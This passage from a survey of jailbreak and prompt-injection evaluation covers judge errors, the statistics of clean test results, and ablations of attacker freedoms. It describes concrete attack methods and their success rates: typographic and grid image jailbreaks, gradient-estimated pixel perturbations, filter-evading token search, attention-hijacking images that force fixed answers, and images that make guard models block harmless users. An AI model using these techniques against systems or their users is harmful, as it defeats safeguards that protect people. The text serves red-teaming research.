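Repeated tries make false positives more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, 50 independent tries per goal will produce a 64% reported success rate on a model that never gave a harmful response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this problem with human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. The human labelers considered only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced sample of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance. The sample left out every response the first judge had labeled safe, including most plain refusals, so the judges would probably do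 better on a model's responses as a whole.

False positives were a particularly serious problem for Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes the characters in a request and can try thousands of times. It had the highest reported success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were really harmful. This correction is crude, because a goal with ten flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a goal with one. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

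Adding more judges may not help. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Requiring four of five judges to agree, as *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* does, removes isolated errors but not shared ones.

Repetition also finds real failures. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times. The refusal check counted at least one success for every request, and the language-model judge did so for half of them. The researchers put the figure at about 42% after their own informal reading.

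### When a test finds nothing

Suppose the judge is reliable and every attack fails. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much this should reassure anyone. Assume that the model is either unsafe, with a harmful response to a share $p_u$ of prompts, or safer, with a lower share $p_s$. An unsafe model gives $n$ harmless responses in a row with probability $(1-p_u)^n$, and a safer one with probability $(1-p_s)^n$. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

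$$\Lambda_0 = \left[\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right]^n$$

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two possible harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result gives

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

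The unsafe model would pass this test 59% of the time. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a pass should lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 44%.

The same test is much stronger for more common failures. If the possible harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has the 1% rate from 50% to about 7%. A single harmful response would still favour the lower rate, because a model with the 1% rate should have produced about five. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

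The number of prompts needed to multiply the odds by a chosen factor $\tau$ is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

where $r$ is $p_s/p_u$. A harm that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many prompts. If a tester can afford at most $N_{\max}$ prompts, a clean result can't provide the required evidence for harm rates below

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

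With 100,000 prompts and a safer model that fails half as often, this boundary is about 0.0014%, or one prompt in 72,000. For rarer harms, even a test with no failures won't halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur argues that developers would need other kinds of evidence if a catastrophic harm were this rare, but doesn't claim that any particular one is, since nobody has reliable figures.

Halving the odds that a model is unsafe may not be enough to justify releasing it. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. The clean result then has to cut the odds to a hundredth, which takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

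### What a failed attack is worth

The same reasoning applies to a search under full input control. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the search breaks an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks a safe one. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit doubles or halves the odds. For a search that breaks nine unsafe models in ten and one safe model in ten, a failure is worth

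$$\left|\log_2 \frac{1-0.9}{1-0.1}\right| = \log_2 9 \approx 3.17 \text{ bits}$$

A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide as much evidence as a failed search, if the two kinds of model have harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the search breaks nine in ten models of both kinds, its failure provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

A success also changes the odds, by a factor of $q_1/q_0$. The table gives both values for several invented searches.

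| Chance of breaking an unsafe model | Chance of breaking a safe model | Evidence of safety if the search fails | Evidence of danger if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 90% | 90% | None | None |
| 99.9% | 90% | 6.64 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 100% | 100% | It never fails | None |

Evaluators assume full control to raise the first column, but the assumption usually raises the second as well. The image attack by Carlini and colleagues broke every open VLM they tested, so it belongs in the last row and evaluators can't use it to rank those models. When a search breaks almost every model, its rare failures can still be strong evidence, as in the fourth row.

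The second column also depends on what "safe" means. If "safe" means resisting a supplier's injections, a user will break many safe models just by asking directly.

Evaluators rarely know $q_1$ or $q_0$. To estimate $q_1$, Kaur recommends running the search on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Carlini and colleagues similarly tested text attacks on cases with known solutions. Laboratories often build suitable models but almost never publish the search's success rate on them. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. If a model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in use, a failed attack is also weaker evidence than the formula implies.

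When attack success rates approach 100%, the number of tries an attack needs can still separate models. Feng and colleagues tested Jailbreak-R1, a language model trained to write attacks, on 159 goals. After 1,000 tries per goal, its success rate was 99.97% on GPT-4.1-mini and 98.66% on Llama-3.1-8B, a difference of about two goals. It took 320 tries to reach 95% on Llama but fewer than 200 on GPT-4.1-mini, so Llama was harder to break by this measure. The ranking still depends on the attack, however. Another attack, ADV-LLM, gave the opposite order, reaching 100% on Llama and 75% on GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000 tries, perhaps because its developers had trained it on an earlier Llama model.

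### When the trials aren't independent

Kaur's formulas add up evidence from separate trials, so the trials must be approximately independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by including several versions of the same request. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (10-1)\times 0.1 = 1.9$. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones.

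Adaptive searches violate the independence assumption much more, because each attempt builds on earlier replies. Kaur therefore counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. By this rule, when Kurakin and colleagues' agents tried 320 injections without breaking a scenario, those attempts count as one failed trial. Even separate scenarios were not independent when the attacker could carry new strategies from one to the next.

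Adaptive search could also make the boundary for rare harms less restrictive. Kaur's calculation assumes that finding a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials. A search that uses feedback from earlier attempts, as projected gradient descent does, might need far fewer, and Kaur considers this the most important open question about the result. The boundary for a fixed list of prompts is therefore a poor guide to what a developer with white-box access could find.

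### Why results are hard to reproduce

Even when testers count carefully, a successful attack can be hard to define. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, contrast jailbreak research with older work on image classifiers, where anyone could check whether a picture's predicted label had changed. "Harmful" has no comparable definition. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness.

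Using a language model as the judge doesn't settle what counts as a successful attack, and an attack that confuses the target may also confuse the judge. If a defence uses the same judge to filter its answers, it will get a perfect score however many harmful answers the judge misses.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler than attacks on classifiers because the model should never produce the forbidden content, whatever the input. But evaluators still have to decide what is forbidden. Rando and colleagues also argued in 2025 that people still found better attacks than automated searches did. GPT-Red has since outperformed human competitors, so this is now less of an obstacle, but better search doesn't make success easier to define.

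Attack success rates on commercial models are hard to reproduce because companies update the models without notice and often patch them against newly published attacks. They may also add filters that outsiders can't see. A researcher who repeats a test and gets a lower rate may have made a mistake, or may be testing a different system under the same name.

Two attempts to rebuild published attacks ran into these difficulties. Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce some reported success rates for their benchmark. They point to differences in models and evaluation settings, and suggest that the older models in the original papers may have been easier to break. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) attributes much of the gap to implementation details, such as when an attack retries. For the six attacks with the largest gaps, its first versions averaged 16.2 percentage points below the published rates.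 Further work on the code reduced the average shortfall to 7.6 points.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state in their papers whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding. One convincing attack can be enough to demonstrate a danger, even without a precise success rate. For measuring scientific progress, they prefer narrower problems with exact rules, like the older limit on how much an attack could change each pixel of an image. Testing whether an attack makes a fixed open-weight model produce a particular string meets that standard, because another laboratory can repeat the test years later and check the result without a judge.

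## How much does each part of full control contribute?

A user with full input control can choose any picture and any words, and may also know the model's weights. A high success rate doesn't show which of these abilities the attack needed. Researchers can find out by removing one, keeping everything else about the attacker the same, and testing again.

If a limit shrinks the set of permitted inputs from $F$ to $F'$, the lost freedom contributed $V_F - V_{F'}$, the difference between the two true worst-case rates, which can't be negative. But testers have only measured rates, which may fall below the true rates by different amounts. A tester who replays an old attack that the new limit happens to block will overestimate the freedom's contribution. A tester whose search under full control was weak may conclude that the freedom contributed nothing, or even that it hurt the attacker.

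### What the picture contains

The researchers behind *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* sent 313 harmful requests to five models. They sent each request alone, then with an unrelated photograph, and then in the form of four published image attacks:

- FigStep writes the request in the picture.
- MML also writes it there, but mirrors or encodes the text and tells the model how to decode it.
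- CS-DJ splits the request into three written parts and puts them in a grid with nine distracting pictures.
- VisCo generates a picture to match an invented conversation about the request.

| Model | Request alone | With an unrelated photograph | CS-DJ | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0% | 28% | 83% (MML) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6% | 0% | 32% | 32% (CS-DJ) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 0% | 29% | 90% (MML) |
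| Gemma-3-4B | 6.7% | 4.8% | 60% | 96% (MML) |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6% | 10.9% | 84% | 84% (CS-DJ) |

Simply attaching a picture had almost no effect, except perhaps on GLM, where success rose by about two points. Attack images raised success much more, but the image may not account for the whole increase, because these attacks also move the request out of the text and put a harmless-looking message in its place. Writing the request on an image, as FigStep does, is not enough on every model. FigStep succeeded 73% of the time on GLM but never on GPT-4o.

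To learn which features of the image matter, the researchers kept the harmful instruction the same and changed the rest of the image. They attributed an effect to a feature only if no other feature they measured had changed. Five comparisons passed their statistical tests, but they attributed the effect to a single feature in only one of them.

That comparison used the CS-DJ grid on Qwen3-VL-8B. In one version, an image generator drew the nine distracting scenes to match the request. In the other, the scenes came from a different request. The swap left the number of tiles, the file size and the pixel statistics essentially unchanged, but lowered the success rate by 11.9 percentage points, from about 23% to 11%. Most of the swapped scenes showed a different kind of harm, so the researchers repeated the test with scenes from the same category, and the success rate still fell by 8.9 points.

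The effect was clear in only one of the five models. On a second set of 119 requests, Qwen's success rate fell from 34% to 28%, but the set was too small to detect a drop of that size reliably. The cause is uncertain. Matching scenes might make the request more persuasive, or mismatched scenes of harm might provoke refusals. The researchers describe a test that would help separate these explanations by swapping in harmless generated scenes, but they did not run it.

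The way the images were put together made a larger difference. On Gemma-3-4B, CS-DJ succeeded 60% of the time when its software placed the distracting photographs on white backgrounds, and 41% when the researchers forced photographs from the same pool into squares. White pixels made up 84% of the first kind of image and 33% of the second, but the photographs were also resized differently, so the white space may not explain the 19-point gap. An attacker with full control can pick the better version, and a tester who tried only the other one would have underestimated the attack.

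### Tests that changed two things at once

CS-DJ argued that visual complexity distracts a model from safety. The dissection seemed at first to confirm this, but its test was flawed. The software always added tiles in the same order, with the three containing the written request last, so the smaller grids had no request in them. Success on Gemma was 16% with one tile, 20% with four and 62% with 12. The researchers then rebuilt the test with a fixed image size but made the same mistake, and measured a rise from 3% to 46%.

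Their corrected version always shows 12 tiles, including the three with text, and varies only how many different pictures fill the other nine. Success on Gemma was 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4% with one, three and nine pictures. On Qwen it rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, which could easily be chance. Varying the distracting pictures had no detectable effect. The number of tiles might still matter, since no version of the test varied it while keeping the request visible.

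A test with FigStep also combined two changes. The success rate on Gemma rose from 29% to 46% when the researchers shrank the written request to a quarter of the image and filled the rest with three coloured squares. When they measured the two changes separately and gave each request three tries, shrinking the text added 1.2 points, which was within the noise, and the squares added 9.5 points.

Claude's results are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that the provider's service intercepted some of the requests. When random noise filled the nine distracting tiles, CS-DJ failed on all 313 requests, but according to the logs the service had intercepted every one, so these failures don't show that the model itself resists strange images. The service also intercepted 42% of requests with matching scenes but only 4% of those with unrelated photographs. Unrelated photographs worked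 better across all requests (32% to 22%), while matching scenes worked better among the requests that were not intercepted (38% to 33%). Neither comparison is a fair test of Claude, because the service may have stopped the requests that were most likely to succeed or those that were least likely to.

The choice of judge adds uncertainty. Results from two automated judges differed by up to 18 percentage points on the same condition, which is more than the effect of mismatched scenes on Qwen under the first judge. That effect appeared under both judges, though, and was 21 points under the second.

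These results would not help much with a filter for suspicious pictures. The researchers tried to detect attack tiles by file size, but a filter that caught 80% of them also flagged 67% of ordinary tiles.

### How far the pixels may change

A malicious user has no reason to keep an image close to the original, but researchers often impose a perturbation budget anyway. Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, measured what the budget costs. They attacked three open VLMs without using gradients from the models. Their method adds a small random pattern $h\Delta$ to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original, and compares the losses:

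$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\mathcal{L}(x+h\Delta)-\mathcal{L}(x-h\Delta)}{2h\Delta_i}$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is the estimated gradient for pixel value $i$, $\Delta_i$ is that pixel's part of the pattern, and $h$ sets the pattern's size. The attack uses this estimate in projected gradient descent, which moves the image in the pattern's direction if the pattern lowers the loss. Two runs of the model give a rough estimate for every pixel at once. The attacker still needs the probabilities of chosen sentences to compute the loss, and many chat services don't provide these.

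The researchers paired each finished image with 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. They measured the share of responses that an automated classifier labeled toxic in at least one of six ways. They also listed results for the white-box attack by Qi and colleagues, which uses the true gradients.

| Model and attack | Clean image | Budget of 16 | Budget of 32 | Budget of 64 | No budget |
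|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, estimated gradients | 34.2% | 55.5% | 56.0% | 57.1% | 64.0% |
| InstructBLIP, true gradients | 34.2% | 61.3% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA, estimated gradients | 9.2% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| LLaVA, true gradients | 9.2% | 30.3% | 52.3% | 51.5% | 50.6% |
| MiniGPT-4, estimated gradients | 34.8% | 47.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 54.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, true gradients | 34.8% | 53.6% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 66.0% |

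Each budget limits how far a pixel can change, measured in steps on a scale of 255. With estimated gradients, most of the increase came at the smallest budget. On InstructBLIP, a budget of 16 steps added 21 points, raising it to 64 added fewer than two more, and removing the limit added another seven. On LLaVA, the extra freedom brought no gain.

With true gradients, toxic output from InstructBLIP fell from 61.3% to 55.7% as the limit on image changes was raised and then removed, which is a case of hardness inversion. The searches optimized the image to make a fixed set of hateful sentences likely, so an image that did better at this may have done worse on the toxicity score. The searches were also erratic. In a separate run with a smaller random pattern, the toxic share was 54% after 10,000 steps, 36% after 30,000 and 47% after 40,000. Differences of a few points between budgets are therefore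 weak evidence about the value of larger changes.

The budget mattered more when the researchers used 40 direct harmful instructions across four categories. For instructions to attack people's identity, success on LLaVA was 12% with a clean image, 34% with a budget of 16, 40% with a budget of 64 and 70% with no limit. The corresponding rates on InstructBLIP were 5%, 55%, 75% and 80%. These percentages are rough because there were so few instructions, but they suggest that the toxicity test understates what an unlimited attacker gains when the task is to overcome a refusal.

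### How many words, and which

The ATLAS 2025 challenge limited the attacker's text to 100 words but placed no such limit on the picture. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. In the first phase, 86 teams had full access to the weights of two open VLMs and attacked them using 180 harmful requests. The best 20 teams advanced to a second phase with 150 harder requests and a third model, which they could not inspect. A language model judged the answers.

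The top scores were 96.95% in the first phase and 93.56% in the second, so 100 words were enough for the best teams. Because both phases had the 100-word cap, the results can't show how much higher the scores would have been without it. One team reported that the cap weakened attacks based on long templates, so it split the harmful request between the image and the text. Several others put the request in a flowchart and used the text to set up a fictional role and ask the model to complete the chart.

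The winner of the second phase had come fifteenth in the first, with 66.67%. The team attributed the earlier result to putting too many of its persuasive techniques in the image, because the models understood written prompts better than words in pictures. For the second phase, it moved some of the techniques into the text. Words in the text may therefore help an attacker more than words in an image, even though images can hold far more of them. Layout also helped in the team's own tests on Qwen2-VL-7B, where a flowchart succeeded on all 150 requests, compared with 138 when the same content was in a single box.

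A different restriction is to let attackers write as much as they like, provided it resembles ordinary text. Many successful attacks contain strings of near-gibberish, which a provider could try to filter out. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, turned this into a precise limit. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens from websites, books, code and other sources. From these counts they estimated the probability $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ that one token follows another. The perplexity of eight tokens in a row is

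$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

The filter rejects a prompt if the perplexity of any run of eight tokens reaches 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text stays below. If each of the seven pairs of adjacent tokens in a run has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. Changing one pair to 1 in a million raises it only to about 373, so a single odd pair would not get the prompt rejected. An attacker can therefore get awkward prose past the filter, but not a long run of pairs that almost never occur.

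The researchers tested 300 harmful requests on ten language models that accept only text. The strongest attack, PRS, wraps the request in a template and improves a string of tokens by random swaps. Without the filter, it succeeded 89% of the time on average. The filter stopped nearly all of the original PRS attacks and those made by GCG, the greedy token search. But when the researchers changed PRS to consider only swaps that would pass the filter, it still succeeded 82% of the time. GCG's success rate fell from 28% to 24%. Three other attacks that already produced more natural text lost at most three points. The ability to use improbable text therefore added about seven points to PRS's success rate, though a test that only replayed the original attacks would have put the figure at almost 89.

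The effect varied by model. Adapted PRS's success rate fell from 82% to 63% on Llama2-7b, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama3.1-8b. With a stricter filter, set so that 95% of ordinary text passes, PRS rarely exceeded 25% on Llama2-7b. That filter would also reject about one innocent input in 20, which many would find unacceptable. Even the lenient filter handled some languages badly, rejecting 0.3% of the test requests in English but 29% in German translation and 69% in Finnish.

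A limit can also increase the computation an attack needs without reducing its success. Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses Llama2-7b's own estimate of how probable the text is. On a set of 50 requests, adapted PRS succeeded 62% of the time against both filters, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the second. A test that allows little computation could therefore make the model look more robust under the second filter than it is.

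### Knowing the model

Taking away access to the weights greatly weakened image attacks made with gradients, at least in early studies. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tried to make a single image that would work with many harmful requests and on other models. They tested more than 40 VLMs and found little or no transfer, even from images optimised against eight models together. Images sometimes worked on a model with the same starting weights but more training data. They didn't work when one model had gone through one stage of vision-language training and the other through two. The researchers concluded that how a model feeds image information into its language network greatly affects transfer.

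Text behaved differently on the same family of VLMs. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) used a version of GCG to make strings of text that did transfer, most strongly between models built on related language models. The paper attributes this to text being the language model's normal kind of data, whereas an image acts more like a direct change to its internal activity. Two models can both read the word "invoice", but a pattern of internal activity that misleads one may not affect the other. This would also fit the success of images containing readable words. MML works without access to a model's weights, as long as the model can read and decode the words, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-4o.

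Newer results on altered images are less discouraging for attackers. Guan and colleagues made images on MiniGPT-4 with estimated gradients and used them on LLaVA, where up to 61.5% of responses were toxic. Images made on LLaVA itself reached 61.4%. The white-box attack transferred much worse, at 17.9%. These results are hard to interpret because LLaVA gave nearly the same result regardless of the budget or which of the three models the image came from, so the details of the image may hardly have mattered. Random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison. The study also covered only three models and reported the best of four budgets for each pair, while the 2024 failures came from a much larger set.

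Losing the weights has a cost in time as well. Attacking InstructBLIP took 22 hours with estimated gradients and three with true ones.

ATLAS suggests that attackers can often avoid this loss by choosing another method. The team that led the white-box phase with 96.95% scored 66.22% in the second phase, although the harder requests may account for much of the drop. The runner-up in the second phase deliberately avoided white-box methods and scored 89.33% with flowcharts and role-play.

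### Which limits cost the attacker most?

The figures come from different attacks and models, so they give only a rough ranking. The last two columns show attack success before and after the attacker loses each freedom.

| What the attacker gives up | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack image and its accompanying text | GPT-4o, CS-DJ | 28% | 1% |
| Gradients from the target itself | LLaVA, white-box image | 52% | 18% |
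| Pictures that match the request | Qwen3-VL-8B, CS-DJ | 23% | 11% |
| Pixel changes above 16 steps | InstructBLIP, toxic output | 64% | 56% |
| Improbable text | Ten language models, adapted PRS | 89% | 82% |

Limits on the form of an input reduced attack success the least, because attackers could usually find another input that met the limits. The lenient perplexity filter is the clearest case, since the researchers adapted the attacks to it. The 100-word cap probably had little effect too, since the best teams did well under it. The larger drops in the first three rows may be partly because the attackers didn't adapt. For example, the attacker who could no longer use the image on GPT-4o sent the bare request and didn't try a text jailbreak.

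The contributions also overlap, so the separate success rates sum to more than the combined rate. One ATLAS team combined small pixel changes with a disguised request and succeeded 91.6% of the time on one of the open models. The pixel changes alone achieved 72.8%, and the disguise alone 64.6%. A defence that blocked only one of the two would still have let the attacker succeed with most requests.

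## What can an attacker do who controls only the image?

In the invoice example, the supplier designs the scan, and an honest clerk uploads it and types the question. The supplier usually wants something the clerk would be allowed to ask for, so jailbreak rates measured under full control don't set an upper bound on the supplier's success rate. Researchers have to test the supplier's position directly. The success rates they report range from 0% to 100%, and much of that spread depends on what they count as success, whether the attacker has the model's weights, and how well the attack searches.

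### Competing with the user's request

Unlike a malicious user, the supplier can't write text that supports the image, so the image has to compete with the clerk's question. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of competition with 21 pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as replying in French and replying in German. They gave six vision-language models one instruction as text and the other as words in an image. The models followed either instruction almost every time when it came alone. When both came together, they followed the text more often, by a factor of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 300 for Kimi-K2.6.

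The models could clearly read the images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because developers teach models to obey instructions mainly through text, while training mostly presents images as things to describe. Their findings support this, since the gap was largely absent in base models, which haven't yet had instruction training, and shrank when the researchers trained a model further on harmless instructions shown as images. The supplier's disadvantage is therefore a by-product of current training, and developers could remove it unintentionally.

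The attacker may also need an exact output. An image classifier assigns a label from a fixed list, but a language model with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens can produce $N^L$ different answers of length $L$. With 100,000 tokens and an answer of ten tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible answers. If the supplier wants the assistant to make a payment, the model has to produce the right function name, account number and amount in the format the software requires, because writing "I will now pay this invoice" does not trigger a payment.

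### Disturbing an answer and choosing one

An attack on an image can cause a disruption, which changes the model's answer in some way, or a targeted injection, which makes the answer contain what the attacker chose. A supplier who wants the clerk to see a false account number needs a targeted injection.

*VisInject* measures the two separately. The researchers chose seven target phrases, including a web address, a request for a card number and a false claim about an election. For each phrase, they optimised an image on two to four small open VLMs. A second network, trained earlier by other researchers, turned this image into a faint pattern that changed no pixel by more than 16 steps out of 255. The researchers added the pattern to seven ordinary pictures, asked the models harmless questions about them, and compared the answers with those for the clean pictures.

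| What counts as success | Share of 6,615 comparisons |
|---|---|
| A program finds the wording clearly different | 66.4% |
| A language-model judge finds the answer substantially or completely different | 46.6% |
| The answer contains anything related to the target phrase | 0.756% (50 cases) |
| The answer contains the target phrase itself | 0.030% (2 cases) |

The first figure is an average across four models. One of them, BLIP-2, gave the same answers as before in all 2,205 of its comparisons, while the other three changed their wording at least 98.6% of the time.

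Both exact successes involved the web address. In one, the user asked a model to extract all the text from a screenshot of code. The model described a web browser and included the attacker's address. In a more typical partial success, on a shipping bill, the attacker wanted the model to ask for a card number, but it invented an account number and a bank. The researchers observed the clearest successes on screenshots and documents, where an address or account number fits naturally into the answer. The 50 answers that contained anything related to the target were spread more widely, with 13 on the bill and 8 on a photograph of a dog.

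The low injection rate may be due more to the attack than to the models. The second network had not been trained to preserve a particular phrase, and the researchers believe it erased much of the original signal. That loss could also explain BLIP-2's apparent immunity, because they never tested the original optimised image on BLIP-2 without the second network.

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, found a similar split with a simpler task. The open model Llava-Next-72B had to choose the breed of a cat or dog from four options. Without an attack, it was wrong on 9% of 500 photographs. The attacker wanted to make it choose a specific wrong breed.

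With a limit of 32 steps per pixel, Zhu's gradient-based transfer attacks raised the error rate to as much as 46.2%, but the model never chose the attacker's breed more than 12.6% of the time. The attack that reached 12.6% had an error rate of 36.8%. If those errors had fallen evenly on the three wrong breeds, the model would have chosen the attacker's breed 12.3% of the time, so the attack caused errors without noticeably steering the model toward that breed.

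Faint written instructions worked much better under the same limit. The model was wrong 77.0% of the time and chose the attacker's breed 76.6% of the time. In a preliminary trial with a picture of a tiger, Zhu found that smaller open models could read instructions in an image but didn't follow them, while the largest open model and several commercial models did both. Models that follow instructions better may therefore be easier to attack this way.

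Some attacks fall between disruption and exact injection. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) change a picture slightly until several open image encoders represent it much like a second picture. They match both the overall representation and groups of small patches. In their examples, commercial models asked to describe the altered picture give descriptions related to the second one. The attacker chooses the subject of the answer but doesn't need exact wording, and doesn't have to override the user's task because the user already asked for a description.

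### One image for many questions

A supplier usually doesn't know what the clerk will ask. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single altered image could force the same answer to different questions. Their attacker has the model's weights and may change each pixel by up to 16 steps. The researchers used five target answers, from a single word to a polite 17-word refusal, and counted a success only if the model's whole response matched the target character for character.

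They started with 100 image-question pairs from each of two datasets. For each image, they added five rephrasings of the original question and five questions unrelated to the image. The table shows their results on the first dataset, along with those for ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Model and attack | Original question | Similar questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
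| InternVL-2.5, PGD | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| InternVL-2.5, Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, PGD | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, PGD | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL, PGD | 96.4% | 83.1% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL, Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 89.0% | 64.5% |

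The improvement comes from controlling attention, the weights that a language model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Wang and colleagues noticed that when a PGD image worked with a new question, the answer's tokens still gave more attention to the image than to the text. When the image failed, this pattern had broken down. They therefore added a penalty to the usual loss on the target answer. For one answer token in one part of the network, it is approximately

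$$\max\left(0,\; r - \frac{\bar{A}_{img}}{\bar{A}_{txt}}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{A}_{img}$ and $\bar{A}_{txt}$ are the average attention weights on image tokens and text tokens, and $r$ is 1.5. If the two averages are equal, the penalty is 0.25. It falls to zero once the image tokens receive 1.5 times as much attention as the text tokens, so the search stops trying to increase that ratio and concentrates on the target answer.

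In a separate test on InternVL-2.5 with one target sentence, removing this penalty cut success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%. The full attack also trains on reworded versions of the question, but that explains little of its advantage, since PGD with the same extra training reached only 12.2%.

These results make the low injection rate in *VisInject* look like a failure of the attack. Both studies allowed the same change per pixel and tested models whose weights were used to make the images. The comparison isn't exact, because *VisInject* used smaller models and reused each pattern across several pictures and models, while Wang and colleagues optimised a new image for each picture and model. Still, 16 steps per pixel were enough to plant a whole sentence. On InternVL-2.5, Wang and colleagues' attack produced sequences of up to 60 random words with a success rate above 90% on the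 original question.

The method's main weakness is that it transfers poorly between models. Images made on InternVL-2.5 had little effect on the other three models. A supplier could use this method against a company that runs a known open-weight model, but probably not against one that uses a commercial model whose weights are private.

### Making a safety filter turn users away

Two of the five target answers in *Attention Hijacking* were refusals. An attacker who can force refusals can stop honest people from using a service. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* studies this attack on guard models, assuming an attacker who knows the guard's weights and publishes altered pictures for others to use.

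The researchers tested four guards with 100 harmless pictures from each of two collections. They adjusted each picture until the guard's image encoder represented it much like a varied set of unsafe images. At the same time, they used practice prompts to make the verdict "unsafe" more likely. For the test, a language model wrote ten new requests for each picture, such as asking what a sign said or for a different background.

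When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 steps, the guards wrongly blocked between 75.6% and 85.9% of these requests. For Llama Guard 3 Vision, the rates were 82.8% and 84.3% on the two collections. On the first collection, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time with its own practice prompts, so not knowing the user's request lowered its success rate by about 16 percentage points. The success rate of an earlier attack that relied only on practice prompts fell further, from 96.5% to 68.7%.

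The attacker could also choose which type of violation the guards reported. Using unsafe images of one kind, the researchers got the guards to report a chosen category, such as violent crime or sexual content, about 77% to 81% of the time. A service that keeps records of violations might then count a false one against an honest user.

These rates are high partly because the task is easier than planting a sentence. A guard gives one of two verdicts and, if it blocks the request, picks a category from a short list. As with *Attention Hijacking*, the images rarely worked on models they weren't made for, with success rates of only 0.7% to 3.7% on other guards. Simple image processing gave limited protection. With a budget of 8 steps, JPEG compression reduced success on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%.

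A jailbreak test would miss this problem even if the tester had full control of the inputs, because it counts harmful requests that get through. A user trying to get a harmful request through has no reason to make the guard block a harmless one.

### Exact actions from commercial models

The supplier's most useful attack would make a commercial model take a chosen action while the clerk asks about something else. *Repeat-After-Me* sets four requirements for a practical attack of this kind:

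- the user gives a real and specific task, which the attacker doesn't write;
- the attacker changes only the image;
- the attack produces a particular harmful result that the attacker has chosen;
- it works on leading commercial models without access to their weights or token probabilities.

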